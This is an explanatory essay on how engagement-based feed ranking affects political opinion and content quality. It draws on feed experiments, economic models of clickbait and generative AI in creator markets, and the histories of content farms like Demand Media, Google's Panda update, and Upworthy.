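Facebook had tried a large change of this kind years earlier, in January 2018, when it began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The formula gave more weight to comments, reshares and reactions such as "haha", "wow" and "angry", and less to clicks and quiet reading. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, said that news people shared and talked about would get a "tailwind", while news they read without discussing would reach fewer people. Facebook presented the change as a way to bring people closer together. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) gives a more commercial purpose, to reverse a fall in engagement.

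The change also cut the reach of Pages, the public profiles of publishers, brands and campaigns. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compared how much politics people saw in their feeds with a forecast of what they would have seen without the change. Of the three Facebook updates it covers, this one altered the make-up of feeds the most. Political content seems to have stayed in feeds despite the demotion of Pages because it starts arguments, which the new formula counted as meaningful interactions.

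*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what such a change does. In the model, people want to know some fact, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each person starts with a rough idea of the answer, and most of these ideas are near the truth. The platform lists news items in order of popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η (eta) is the extra weight the platform gives to likes and shares.

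Research on social media supports the model's assumptions about how people behave. In the model, people tend to click on items near the top of the list and on items that take their side. They like or share an item only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views like and share more often than moderates.

Suppose that 5% of the people who click on a balanced article share it, and 20% of those who click on an extreme one do. If a click counts as 1 and a share as η, each click adds an average of 1 + 0.05η to the balanced article's popularity and 1 + 0.2η to the extreme one's.

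| Extra weight on likes and shares (η) | Balanced article, popularity per click | Extreme article, popularity per click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 6 | 21 |

With no extra weight, the two articles gain equally from each click. As the weight, η, rises, the extreme article climbs the list, more people click on it because it is near the top, and those clicks push it higher. Germano and colleagues prove that a higher η increases engagement, the average distance between the truth and what people read, and the gap between what the two sides read. A platform seeking engagement will therefore set η higher than is good for its users' understanding. Moderates lose too, because the ranker shows them what the keenest sharers chose.

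The model links extreme views to false ones by assumption. Its main results place the truth in the middle of people's beliefs, which fits questions about a well-studied vaccine better than those on which a small minority turns out to be right. The model also counts engagement as endorsement. Facebook's change rewarded comments as well, and many comments are objections, so the model leaves out the angry replies that Epstein and colleagues describe.

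The researchers tested the model with surveys from Italy and the United States taken before and after the 2018 change. They compared people who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, with people who didn't. After the change, the online group became more likely to report extreme positions and more hostile to other parties, relative to the other group. This fits the model, but the comparison only works if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Italy's general election in March 2018 involved a lot of online campaigning, which could also have caused the difference there.

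### Do ranked feeds change opinions?

An experiment can deal with this problem by assigning feeds at random. Gauthier and colleagues did this in the summer of 2023, paying active X users in the United States to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% had used the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested both switching the ranker on for people who had not been using it and switching it off for people who had.

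Switching on the ranked feed moved opinions to the right. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who did not switch. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a favourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. The change came mostly from Republicans and independents. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. People did not change party or come to dislike the other party more.

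Switching the ranker off had no comparable effect on these opinions. A small sample doesn't explain this, since 3,759 participants had started on the ranked feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is whom people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and their "Following" feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched. Someone who leaves the ranked feed still follows those accounts, so switching the ranker off doesn't undo its effect.

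The asymmetry may instead arise because people who choose a chronological feed already differ from other users. They were more educated and used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the sample to even out these differences, but they could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish for control.

An earlier and better-known experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta to put consenting Facebook and Instagram users on chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Over three months, their political attitudes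 did not detectably change.

| | X, ranker switched on | X, ranker switched off | Facebook and Instagram, ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the platform | Higher | Slightly lower, possibly by chance | Much lower |
| Views on policy and news | Somewhat more conservative | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Hostility to the other party | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |

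The two experiments agree where they overlap. Other experiments in the Meta collaboration reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and they didn't change attitudes either, as Andrew Guess discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. The X experiment showed that a feed's effect can remain after someone leaves it, so the Meta results are weaker evidence that ranking does not affect politics than commentators have sometimes taken them to be. But it doesn't show that the same happened on Facebook, where nobody has run the experiment in the other direction.

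None of these experiments could measure the effect of a platform changing its ranking for everyone. Politicians and publishers would then adjust what they post, and even people on chronological feeds would see those changes.

Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once. In the Facebook experiment, it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes may have offset each other. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment on X that changed only one thing. For a week, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in volunteers' feeds. People who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the other party, and people who saw fewer felt warmer. The experiment was short, and these changes in feeling may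 fade.

### How far results from X carry over

Rankers on different platforms can push in opposite directions. In 2023 X's ranker showed people slightly more politics than a chronological feed did, while in 2020 Facebook's and Instagram's rankers showed them less politics and fewer untrustworthy sources. Meta's ranking therefore improved substance if it is measured by the average reliability of sources, though Facebook's also raised the amount of incivility. Part of the reason is the chronological feed used for comparison. On Facebook, that feed mixes in posts from every group and Page a person has joined or followed, with no penalty for accounts that post constantly, as an expert notes in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election?*

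Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, allows a cleaner test because anyone can build a feed for it. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a team led by William Brady, who also led the 2017 study of moral-emotional words, recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The team wrote its own engagement-based ranker and compared it with a chronological feed and a redesigned one. The researchers therefore knew exactly what their ranker optimised, which outsiders cannot know about X's.

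According to Northwestern University (2026), the engagement-based feed contained more moral outrage and politics, and left people with a less accurate idea of what others on the platform considered normal. People on the chronological feed still enjoyed Bluesky, whereas the Facebook users drifted away from their chronological feed. That may be because Bluesky's feed is chronological by default, so its users choose which accounts to follow with that in mind. The participants weren't entirely typical users, as they had agreed to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week.

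Evidence from X and from a purpose-built ranker on Bluesky supports the finding that engagement-based ranking amplifies outrage, and the drop in incivility on Facebook's chronological feed is consistent with this. The evidence for a rightward shift in opinions comes from one platform in one summer. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that X's ranker promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative content at that time and place. The same design could favour the left elsewhere.

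*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that each platform's users engaged most with news that matched the platform's dominant politics. On all seven, including the left-leaning ones, when the same person linked to both better and worse news sites, the links to worse sites got more engagement. The study measured people's reactions, not the effect of any ranker, but a ranker that learned from those reactions would tend to promote weaker sources on any of the seven.

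Platforms can override that tendency, and later stop doing so. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracks reactions to more than five million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions fell sharply while Facebook was demoting news, although the organisations kept posting, and reactions to Pages about sport, entertainment and shopping did not fall in the same way. Facebook ended the policy in January 2025. Findings about how Facebook ranked news in 2020 or 2023 may therefore not hold in 2026, and X has also changed its ranker several times since the experiments there.

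The findings probably apply least well to services where people seldom reply. Gauthier and colleagues mention studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence that either one limits people to opinions they already hold. On a video app that ranks mainly by viewing time, angry replies matter less, and the ranking is more likely to err by promoting clips that people find hard to stop watching but don't value.

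## Why does competition push creators towards tricks, even when quality also pays?

Comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds treat the posts as fixed, but creators change what they make when they see what spreads. Someone who explains a tax rule well will usually get more views than someone who explains it badly, so competition for views should improve the explanations. But a title promising a secret that the tax office is hiding also attracts views. Such a title is a gaming trick, a feature that raises engagement while making the item worse for the user. It takes a minute to write, whereas a good explanation takes days. If two explanations are equally good, the one with the misleading title gets the place in the feed.

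*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this rivalry as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality, q, and how many tricks, g, to put into it. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so at a lower cost. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they reject any item that would leave them worse off than closing the app, which has a utility of 0. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those a user would accept. That item's creator wins a prize, but every creator pays their own production costs, since a video costs the same to make whether or not anyone watches it.

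### Two creators and one prize

Suppose that two creators compete for a prize of 1, that a unit of quality costs 1, and that tricks are free. All users are alike, and the rest of the game is:

- engagement = q + g
- user's utility = 1 + q − g

The 1 in the second line is the value of an honest post that took no effort, such as a friend's holiday snap.

Tricks raise engagement, so a creator who has settled on quality q will add them until their level, g, reaches q + 1, the most the user will accept before leaving. The user's utility is therefore always 0. Higher quality still benefits the creator, because each extra unit adds engagement directly and also allows one more unit of tricks without losing the user.

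Neither creator can stick to one level of quality. If one always chose 0.5, the other could choose 0.51 and win every time. They would keep outbidding each other until quality cost almost as much as the prize. One would then do better to spend nothing, and the bidding would start again. In the stable outcome, each creator chooses at random, with every level of quality between 0 and 1 equally likely. A creator who chooses 0.7 then wins 70% of the time, so they earn 0.7 on average and spend 0.7. Every other level also breaks even. The higher of the two qualities averages 2/3.

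The table compares this outcome with three alternatives. All the figures are averages for the item that the user sees.

| How the platform chooses | Cost of a unit of tricks | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement | 1/3 | 0.26 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 0.04 |
| By quality alone | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
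| At random | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement and ranking by quality produce equally good work in the first and third rows, but under engagement ranking the tricks cancel out everything the user would have gained from that work. Random recommendation gives creators no reason to make an effort, so the user sees an honest snapshot worth 1. Creators also prefer random recommendation, because each wins half the time without any effort, whereas under the other rules the effort they put into competing uses up the whole value of the prize.

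Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random recommendation when users are alike and get some value from an effortless post. If such a post is worth nothing or less to them, users get zero net benefit under either method. The finding that engagement ranking is worse fits friends' photos and jokes better than medical advice, where a post that took no effort may be useless or harmful.

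Ranking by quality alone is an idealised comparison, because platforms can't observe quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform could approximate such a ranking by asking some users what they thought of the content they saw.

### Why dearer tricks can mean worse posts

In the game, quality falls when tricks take more effort. When a unit of tricks takes a third as much effort as a unit of quality, the most ambitious post a creator will make has 0.5 units of quality and 1.5 units of tricks. The two parts take equal effort, so half the effort the prize justifies now goes into tricks. A third of posts have no quality, because a creator who expects to put in little effort does better by adding a few tricks to an otherwise effortless post. The average quality of the winning post falls from 0.67 to 7/27, or about 0.26. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when users are alike,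 this average falls steadily as tricks take more effort, and that engagement ranking matches quality ranking on this measure only when tricks take no effort.

They conclude that platforms should publish their ranking formulas. Gaming a secret formula takes extra effort because creators must work out what it rewards, so publishing it makes tricks easier and leaves creators more effort to put into quality. They suggest that Twitter's release of its code in 2023 may have helped. But users don't benefit from the higher quality. In the example, when tricks take no effort, quality rises from 0.26 to 0.67 but the user's utility falls from 0.04 to 0, because creators add enough tricks to offset everything the user gains from the content.

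Reducing the engagement that tricks earn works better than raising their cost. Suppose a unit of tricks still costs 1/3, but the platform counts it as only 0.3 units of engagement. Quality then costs less per unit of engagement, so creators stop using tricks and the user's utility rises to 1.67. If tricks are free, the same discount does nothing, because creators will add free tricks for any reward. The theorems assume throughout that tricks bring more engagement for their cost than quality does, so they would not apply to a platform that could reverse this.

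### Clickbait on good work

In the game, clickbait and quality rise together, though people often think of clickbait as a substitute for quality. When users are alike and tricks take creators some effort or money, an item with more tricks never has lower quality than one with fewer, because users put up with a lurid headline only if the article is good enough to make up for it. This could explain why serious newspapers also write teasing headlines.

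Immorlica and colleagues checked this prediction on survey responses that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured tricks by the anger that readers saw in a tweet and quality by its number of likes, then calculated the rank correlation between the two.

| | All tweets | Political tweets | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

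All six figures are positive but small, and the last is indistinguishable from zero. Immorlica and colleagues suggest the link may look weak because people use the anger scale differently.

Likes are a poor measure of quality here because a like is a form of engagement. An angry tweet can attract likes from people who feel the same anger, however little work went into it, so we would expect a weak positive correlation between anger and likes if anger simply spreads well. Many other emotions, including pleasant ones, were also positively correlated with likes. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, such as ratings by people who know the subject.

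### When users tolerate different amounts

The results change when some users tolerate more tricks than others. A post with enough tricks to win over the most tolerant users drives away the rest. Each creator therefore aims at one group and, with a smaller audience to win, puts less effort into quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases where tricks take no effort and engagement ranking gives an average quality of at most 1/N, where N is the number of groups (0.1 for ten groups), while quality ranking gives 2/3.

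In some of these cases, engagement ranking even produces less engagement than quality ranking would, because it discourages creators from making work that people would have engaged with. This can't happen when users are alike, as the table shows. Engagement ranking also gives users less utility than random recommendation, but only for some audiences. In examples based on watch time with two groups of users, it does better than random recommendation when the groups are fairly similar and worse when they are far apart.

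### What cheaper production changes

In this game, generative AI can reduce the effort creators need to make content. If it mainly makes tricks easier to produce, by writing fifty headlines in a few seconds, the example moves from the second row of the first table to the first row, where quality is higher but users get no benefit.

If AI makes good work cheaper, quality should rise. Suppose AI halves the cost of quality and tricks are still free. The winning post's average quality doubles to 1.33, but creators add tricks to match, so the user's utility stays at 0. Under quality ranking, the user's utility would be 2.33. If tricks instead cost 1/3 a unit and AI cuts the cost of quality to 1/4, creators drop tricks altogether, even under engagement ranking. AI should therefore improve what people see if it makes good work cost less than tricks that bring the same engagement.

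In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) assume that AI replaces labour in low-quality production but only assists it in high-quality work. In their model, thin posts therefore become almost free to make while good ones remain expensive, so producers make more thin posts. The assumption becomes less likely to hold as AI models improve. It is probably closest to the truth for work such as reporting, where someone has to find out things that nobody has written down.

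Cheaper production also attracts more creators. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, point out that a fixed pool of money has to cover everyone's costs. If n creators share a pool of 1, they can spend at most 1/n each on average without making a loss. If an item's cost is the square of its quality, average quality then cannot exceed 1/√n. That limit is 0.1 for 100 creators and 0.01 for 10,000.

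Zhu and colleagues prove that when a platform pays by rank, and a perfect item would cost more than the whole prize pool, a newcomer with the same costs as everyone else cannot expect a profit. AI weakens this barrier because newcomers who use it may have lower costs. When a platform pays in proportion to quality, whether a newcomer can profit depends on the cost of making something barely passable, which is the kind of work AI makes cheapest. If ten creators each pay 1 per unit of quality, an eleventh whose first units cost less than about 1.11 each can profit. Zhu and colleagues suggest charging creators an entry fee and adding the money to the prizes, which they prove can raise quality.

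Many thin posts lower the average quality of everything on a platform, but not necessarily of what people see. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, prove that users see the best work when the top item takes the whole prize. The average over everything posted is highest when all but the last creator share the prize equally, if each improvement takes more effort than the one before. A platform could therefore host many thin posts and still show people good work, provided that it ranks by quality. But Zhu and colleagues interpret quality as the chance that a user engages with an item, and a misleading title also raises that chance.

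The flood of AI-made content may also make good work harder to find. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a market in which each additional AI-made item adds to everyone's search costs and human work of middling quality disappears. In this model, cheaper AI reduces total welfare if search costs are high enough, even though prices fall, and raises it if they are low. Whether cheaper AI helps therefore depends on how well search engines and feeds filter, which the model takes as given.

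### When AI makes the wrong mix

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, examines variety instead of quality. In this model, AI-made and human-made items are equally good, but AI makes too many of some kinds and too few of others. In Chaimanowong's example, people viewing pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball prefer different breeds, poses and backgrounds.

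Suppose that half of viewers want labradors and half want whippets, that creators are split the same way, and that an AI tool produces labradors nine times out of ten. Each creator can make a picture of their preferred breed by hand, at a cost, or use the tool for free and accept whatever it produces. They could steer the tool more carefully, but the model treats that effort as a separate cost. A picture earns more when its breed is scarce relative to demand.

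The mix can't stay balanced. If half the pictures showed whippets, every picture would earn the same, so everyone would use the tool instead of making pictures by hand, and whippets would fall to 10% of the pictures. Chaimanowong calls this result "AI-slop" and proves that it holds whenever the tool's output differs at all from the mix people want. As whippets become scarce, hand-made whippet pictures earn more, and some creators go back to making them.

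Chaimanowong studies a bonus for any item that earns more than a set amount. The platform doesn't need to detect AI, because high earnings suggest that an item is scarce. The figures below use the paper's formulas and assume that creators keep 15% of revenue and that a hand-made picture costs as much to make as it would earn in a balanced market.

| | Whippets' share of pictures | Pictures made by hand |
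|---|---|---|
| Mix that viewers want | 50% | |
| Everyone uses the AI tool | 10% | 0% |
| Some creators work by hand, no bonus | 14% | 5% |
| Bonus that maximises the platform's profit | 28% | 20% |

The bonus doubles the supply of whippets but leaves it well short of demand. The bonus is worth about 60% of the cost of a hand-made picture, and it also goes to AI-made whippets, since the platform can't tell them from hand-made ones. A larger bonus would bring the mix closer to what viewers want, but a platform that cares about profit won't raise it that far. No bonus of this kind restores the original mix exactly or eliminates AI pictures, and too large a bonus leaves the market with no stable outcome.

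Improving the tool can make things worse for the minority. If it produced whippets 20% of the time, all creators would use it, and the platform would make the most profit by paying no bonus. Viewers would then see fewer whippets than with the worse tool and the bonus.

The mix can also drift if developers train each new version of the tool on the platform's latest content. In one simulation, viewers' tastes clustered around two points on a scale, −2 and 2. After ten rounds without a bonus, most of the content sat near 0, where hardly anyone wanted it. With a bonus, the content stayed clustered around both points, and the platform's total profit over the ten rounds was about 8% higher. The simulation did not let developers mix in older human work, as real developers can.

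The bonus would not solve the clickbait problem, because it rewards whatever earns the most, and where creators can use tricks, a misleading title raises earnings too. It works in Chaimanowong's model because high earnings there can only mean that people wanted something and couldn't find enough of it.

### Paying for training data, and for effort

Many proposals would pay creators when AI companies train on their work. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a marketplace like Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, where customers can buy a photographer's picture or generate one with AI trained on the photographers' work. Without payment for training, the platform has to make sure a weaker photographer still sells enough pictures, or she will leave and take her work out of the training data. If she gets a share of the AI revenue,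 she will stay even when her sales fall, so the platform can raise the price of photographers' pictures and steer customers to AI until she sells nothing and only supplies data.

The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases, so the payment rule alone causes the displacement. Both photographers earn more with payment, and the total gain is larger, but customers are worse off because they pay more. As AI improves, the platform moves more customers to it, until the stronger photographer also sells nothing. The result weakens if customers find it hard to get what they want from the AI. A free feed has no price to raise, but a platform could steer people in a similar way by recommending creators' work less.

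Creators also use AI that learns from other creators. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models a market where one creator's effort improves everyone's work through a shared AI tool, which tempts each creator to do less and rely on the others. Paying only the best item, or paying in proportion to quality, can then leave the market with no stable outcome. The researchers propose fixing each creator's share in advance and multiplying it by the quality of their work to set their pay, so that one creator's success no longer takes money from another. This always gives a stable outcome, and if there are several, one suits every creator best. However, finding the shares that produce the most total quality is computationally very hard, and the scheme needs a measure of quality that creators can't game.

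### Can human creators stay in the market?

Models of direct competition between humans and AI disagree, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much AI depends on new human work. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, found that the two can coexist stably when each side's share of the audience depends on its effort compared with everyone else's. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) describes fields where people eventually stop making anything on each topic, and the best they can do is delay that moment and earn what they can before it. Where AI gets worse without new human work, audiences may come back to human creators, giving those creators a reason to return.

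Platforms may gain more than anyone else in either case. In a simulation in *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025), adding AI raised the platform's average revenue from −30.9 to −16.5 and total social welfare from −5.7 to −4.5. These are invented markets, as the negative totals show, and the size of the gap depends on the starting values.

### What if users can't judge before they click?

The clickbait game assumes that users know what an item is worth to them before they open it, and that the platform knows which items each user would reject. Clickbait works largely because the first assumption is false. People who discover the trick only after clicking can end up worse off than if they had closed the app, so the game probably understates the harm from a single misleading headline.

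*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) describes a market in which audiences decide how carefully to choose content and producers decide how much effort to put into it. If choosing carefully becomes too much work, audiences stop doing it, producers stop making an effort, and the market fills with repetitive and manipulative material. Generative AI could push a market towards this outcome by making poor work look like good work, because a rise in quality helps little if people can't recognise it.

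Labels might make judging easier, but only if how a post was made is a good guide to whether it is worth people's time. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a rule that creators must disclose AI use, with imperfect detection of those who don't. In the model, a platform gains from the rule only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. The rule lowers creators' earnings overall, and when AI is good, it can suppress good work because viewers value anything with the label less.

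### Reputation and loyal audiences

Each creator in the clickbait game makes one item for one visit, so nobody loses future viewers by disappointing people. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, found that the prospect of future recommendations may give creators only a little more reason to do good work now. In their model, the platform recommends creators based on their past work, using standard learning algorithms that adjust less and less as evidence accumulates. Eventually, one more good video barely changes a creator's chance of being recommended, but it takes just as much effort to make.

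For example, suppose the learning rate, which sets how strongly the algorithm responds to new evidence, is 1/√t in round t. Suppose also that creators value the next round 10% less than the current one, and that the cost of a video is the square of the effort put into it. By Hu and colleagues' formula, effort is then at most about 9/√t, which is 0.9 after 100 rounds and 0.09 after 10,000. Effort lasts if the algorithm instead punishes creators who fall below a set standard, though the level it can sustain falls as the number of creators grows. Real feeds retrain on recent behaviour, so they may keep responding to new work more than these algorithms do.

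Reputation also depends on what the platform records. If it records only engagement, a creator whose tricks work builds a good record on the platform but a bad reputation with viewers.

Loyal audiences, such as newsletter subscribers or people who go straight to a favourite channel, can leave if they feel cheated, even if the feed still ranks the creator's work highly. This gives the creator a reason to offer them more than the bare minimum. Creators in the clickbait game lack that reason because they earn only from being recommended. Loyalty may not favour substance, though, since a commentator can keep devoted followers by attacking their opponents every day.

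Even without loyalty, users do better when they have a better alternative. In the two-creator example with free tricks, they get exactly what closing the app is worth to them. If that were worth 0.5 instead of 0, creators would have to use half a unit less of tricks, and users would get 0.5. Generative AI could improve the alternative. *Flattening Supply Chains* (2025) considers consumers who can make their own content with the same tools as creators. Better tools make it easier for creators to do good work, but they also give consumers more reason to do without creators.

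## What happened in the blogspam, content-farm and clickbait cycles?

Real publishers have faced the incentives those models describe. Between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s, some built businesses on search traffic, some on Facebook's feed, and some on advertising systems that paid for almost any kind of visitor. They grew quickly because another company's software sent them visitors or money, and most shrank when that company changed it.

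### Writing for the search box

Blogspammers got both free visitors and advertising income from Google. Its search engine sent people to any page that ranked well, and its AdSense programme, which opened in 2003, placed adverts on almost any website and shared the income. Spammers filled free blogs with copied posts and linked them to one another, because Google counted links as a sign that a page was worth reading. In January 2011, Google reported that outright spam had declined and that people were now complaining about content farms, businesses that mass-produce cheap articles on topics picked for traffic. Content farms paid people to write new articles, so a filter that looked for copied text would not catch them.

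Demand Media ran the best-known content farm. About.com and Weblogs Inc. had already employed large teams to answer popular search queries, according to MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010). Demand Media let software choose most of its topics. Daniel Roth's *The Answer Factory* (Wired, 2009) describes how the software combined what people were typing into search engines, what advertisers would pay to appear beside those words, and how many pages already covered the subject. Topics chosen this way earned 4.9 times as much as topics chosen by the company's editors.

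Demand Media treated each article as an investment. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2011, the annual report it filed with the US financial regulator, it aimed to create only items whose predicted return exceeded a set minimum. Suppose an article costs $20 and earns $5 in advertising for every thousand views. With four readers a day it brings in $7.30 a year, a return of about 24% a year over five years. Even very obscure questions were therefore worth answering, such as how to put on a Speedo, which the company's main site, eHow, explained. But if the same article drew only two readers a day, it would not earn back its cost in five years.

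Writers received $15 to $20 per story, and by Roth's account a copy editor earned $2.50 and a fact-checker $1. An adjunct professor told MediaShift (2010) that he earned about $45 an hour by choosing easy titles and writing at least three articles an hour. An article that took him a morning to research would have paid the same $15. Some rivals paid less, and Yahoo's Associated Content offered as little as five cents for some pieces. Demand Media acknowledged in its 2011 report that a weak job market and newspaper layoffs had helped it find writers.

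Demand Media's chief executive, Richard Rosenblatt, described an assembly line that turned out about 4,000 articles a day, with about eleven people working on each one, in an interview for *Demand Media's scientific approach to news* (Roizen, 2009). By the end of 2011, its site eHow held more than three million articles. The company depended heavily on Google that year, with Google searches supplying about 54% of eHow's page views and arrangements with Google supplying 33% of the whole company's revenue.

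Investors were initially keen on Demand Media, whose shares rose 33% on their first day of trading in January 2011. Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011) put the company's value at nearly $1.9 billion, more than that of the New York Times Company. Part of this value came from a separate business registering domain names. Yahoo and AOL had already started similar writing operations.

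### Panda

Less than a month after the flotation, Google changed its rankings in an update code-named Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) describes the aim as lowering the rankings of sites that copied others, added little or were "just not very useful", and raising those of sites with original research and reporting. The change noticeably affected 11.8% of US queries.

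Google offered some evidence that users agreed with its judgement. A week before Panda, it had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites, although Google had not used the blocking data to build it. Blocking is a form of stated preference, since people did it deliberately. However, the evidence covers only the most-blocked sites and only the sort of user who installs a blocking tool in its first week.

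eHow escaped the update at first, while rivals such as Mahalo fell, according to measurements by Sistrix, a firm that tracks search rankings, reported in Weintraub (2011), *Who got knocked in Google’s algorithm update?* In April, Google extended Panda to all searches in English and to more low-quality sites. Sistrix estimated that eHow's placement in search results fell by 66% that month, but Demand Media, eHow's owner, called that figure "significantly overstated", according to Poynter's *Demand Media shares drop as it defends eHow decline*. Demand Media reported a 20% fall in search referrals and a 12% fall in eHow's page views. Those two figures are roughly consistent. If Google supplied just over half of eHow's page views, losing a fifth of them would cut the total by about 11%.

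Despite the 12% fall, the company's revenue rose to $78 million in the third quarter of 2011, from $65 million a year earlier. Old articles kept earning at no further cost, but each new one cost $20 and was forecast to earn less. For *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*, Mangalindan (2011) spoke to freelancers who had once seen tens of thousands of assignments a day and now saw about 500, sometimes only 150. One former newspaper editor got up at midnight to wait for titles and accepted whatever appeared without reading it. By that November the shares had lost nearly 69% of their value.

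The decline in traffic continued for years. eHow had more than 48 million American visitors in January 2012. Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2013 gives about 30 million for February 2014, and its *Form 10-K* for 2015 gives nearly 24 million for January 2016. In the later filing, the company explained that Google's changes in 2013 had hurt it more than the earlier ones, and that Bing and Yahoo had begun making similar changes in 2014.

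Demand Media survived by cutting most of its eHow articles and relying more on online shops. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Content Sites Falling Short* reports that the company deleted 2.4 million eHow articles, kept 625,000, and earned 41% of its 2015 revenue from online shops selling art and printed goods. Its market value had fallen from more than $2 billion to about $100 million, partly because it split off its domain-name business in 2014. Sean Moriarty, who became chief executive that year, called the original model a "moment-in-time arbitrage opportunity", meaning a chance to profit from a temporary gap between the cost of cheap articles and the value of search traffic. He said of such opportunities that platforms "squeeze them out violently".

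Panda is also some of the better evidence that content farms displaced better work, because demoting a page improves search results only if something better takes its place. When Google extended Panda to most other languages in August 2011, it reported that search quality had improved "across the board". However, Google was judging its own change, and some of eHow's obscure articles may have been the only answer available.

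Google also accepted that it would make some mistakes. Amit Singhal, a senior Google engineer, described the algorithm as very accurate and ruled out manual exceptions (Singhal, 2011). He told site owners who felt wrongly demoted to re-examine their sites and said they could post in a help forum. Honest owners had to work out for themselves which page or feature had caused the demotion, since nobody would tell them.

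### Upworthy and the curiosity headline

While search traffic was becoming harder to exploit, Facebook was sending more visitors to other sites than ever. Facebook engineers Kacholia and Ji reported in *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* (2013) that average referrals to media sites had risen more than 170% in a year. Upworthy, which Eli Pariser and Peter Koechley launched in 2012, grew on this traffic faster than almost any site before it.

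Upworthy's editors chose topics they thought important, often social issues, and tested only afterwards, when they wrote the headline. The site asked its writers to draft 25 headlines for each story and tested several of them in experiments that Robertson and colleagues later analysed. Most items cost little because the site usually embedded someone else's video and added a short caption. Revenue came later, partly from brands that sponsored stories.

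Upworthy's headlines typically hid the subject of the story, so that people had to click to find out. One headline, for a video about American health care, promised a talk in which the fifth sentence "blew my mind. And made me a little sick". Pariser told NPR's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017) that this headline deserved two out of ten.

The Awl's *Platform Patched* explains that Upworthy differed from ordinary clickbait because many of its videos were long and moving, so people stayed to watch and then shared them. Facebook therefore recorded clicks, shares and time spent, all of which suggested the material was good. Upworthy even campaigned for the industry to measure success by minutes of attention instead of page views.

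### Facebook's four changes

Between 2013 and 2017, Facebook changed its ranking several times to reduce what it considered empty content. The changes became more precise as its engineers began reading headlines instead of measuring users' reactions.

| Date | What Facebook used | What it demoted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Surveys in which people preferred good articles to memes, and clicks on articles on mobile phones | Meme photos |
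| August 2014 | Time spent away from Facebook after a click, and likes, comments and shares compared with clicks | Links that people clicked but quickly left or ignored |
| August 2016 | Typical wording of headlines that withheld information or exaggerated | Publishers that relied heavily on such headlines |
| May 2017 | Separate signals for withholding and for exaggerating | Individual posts |

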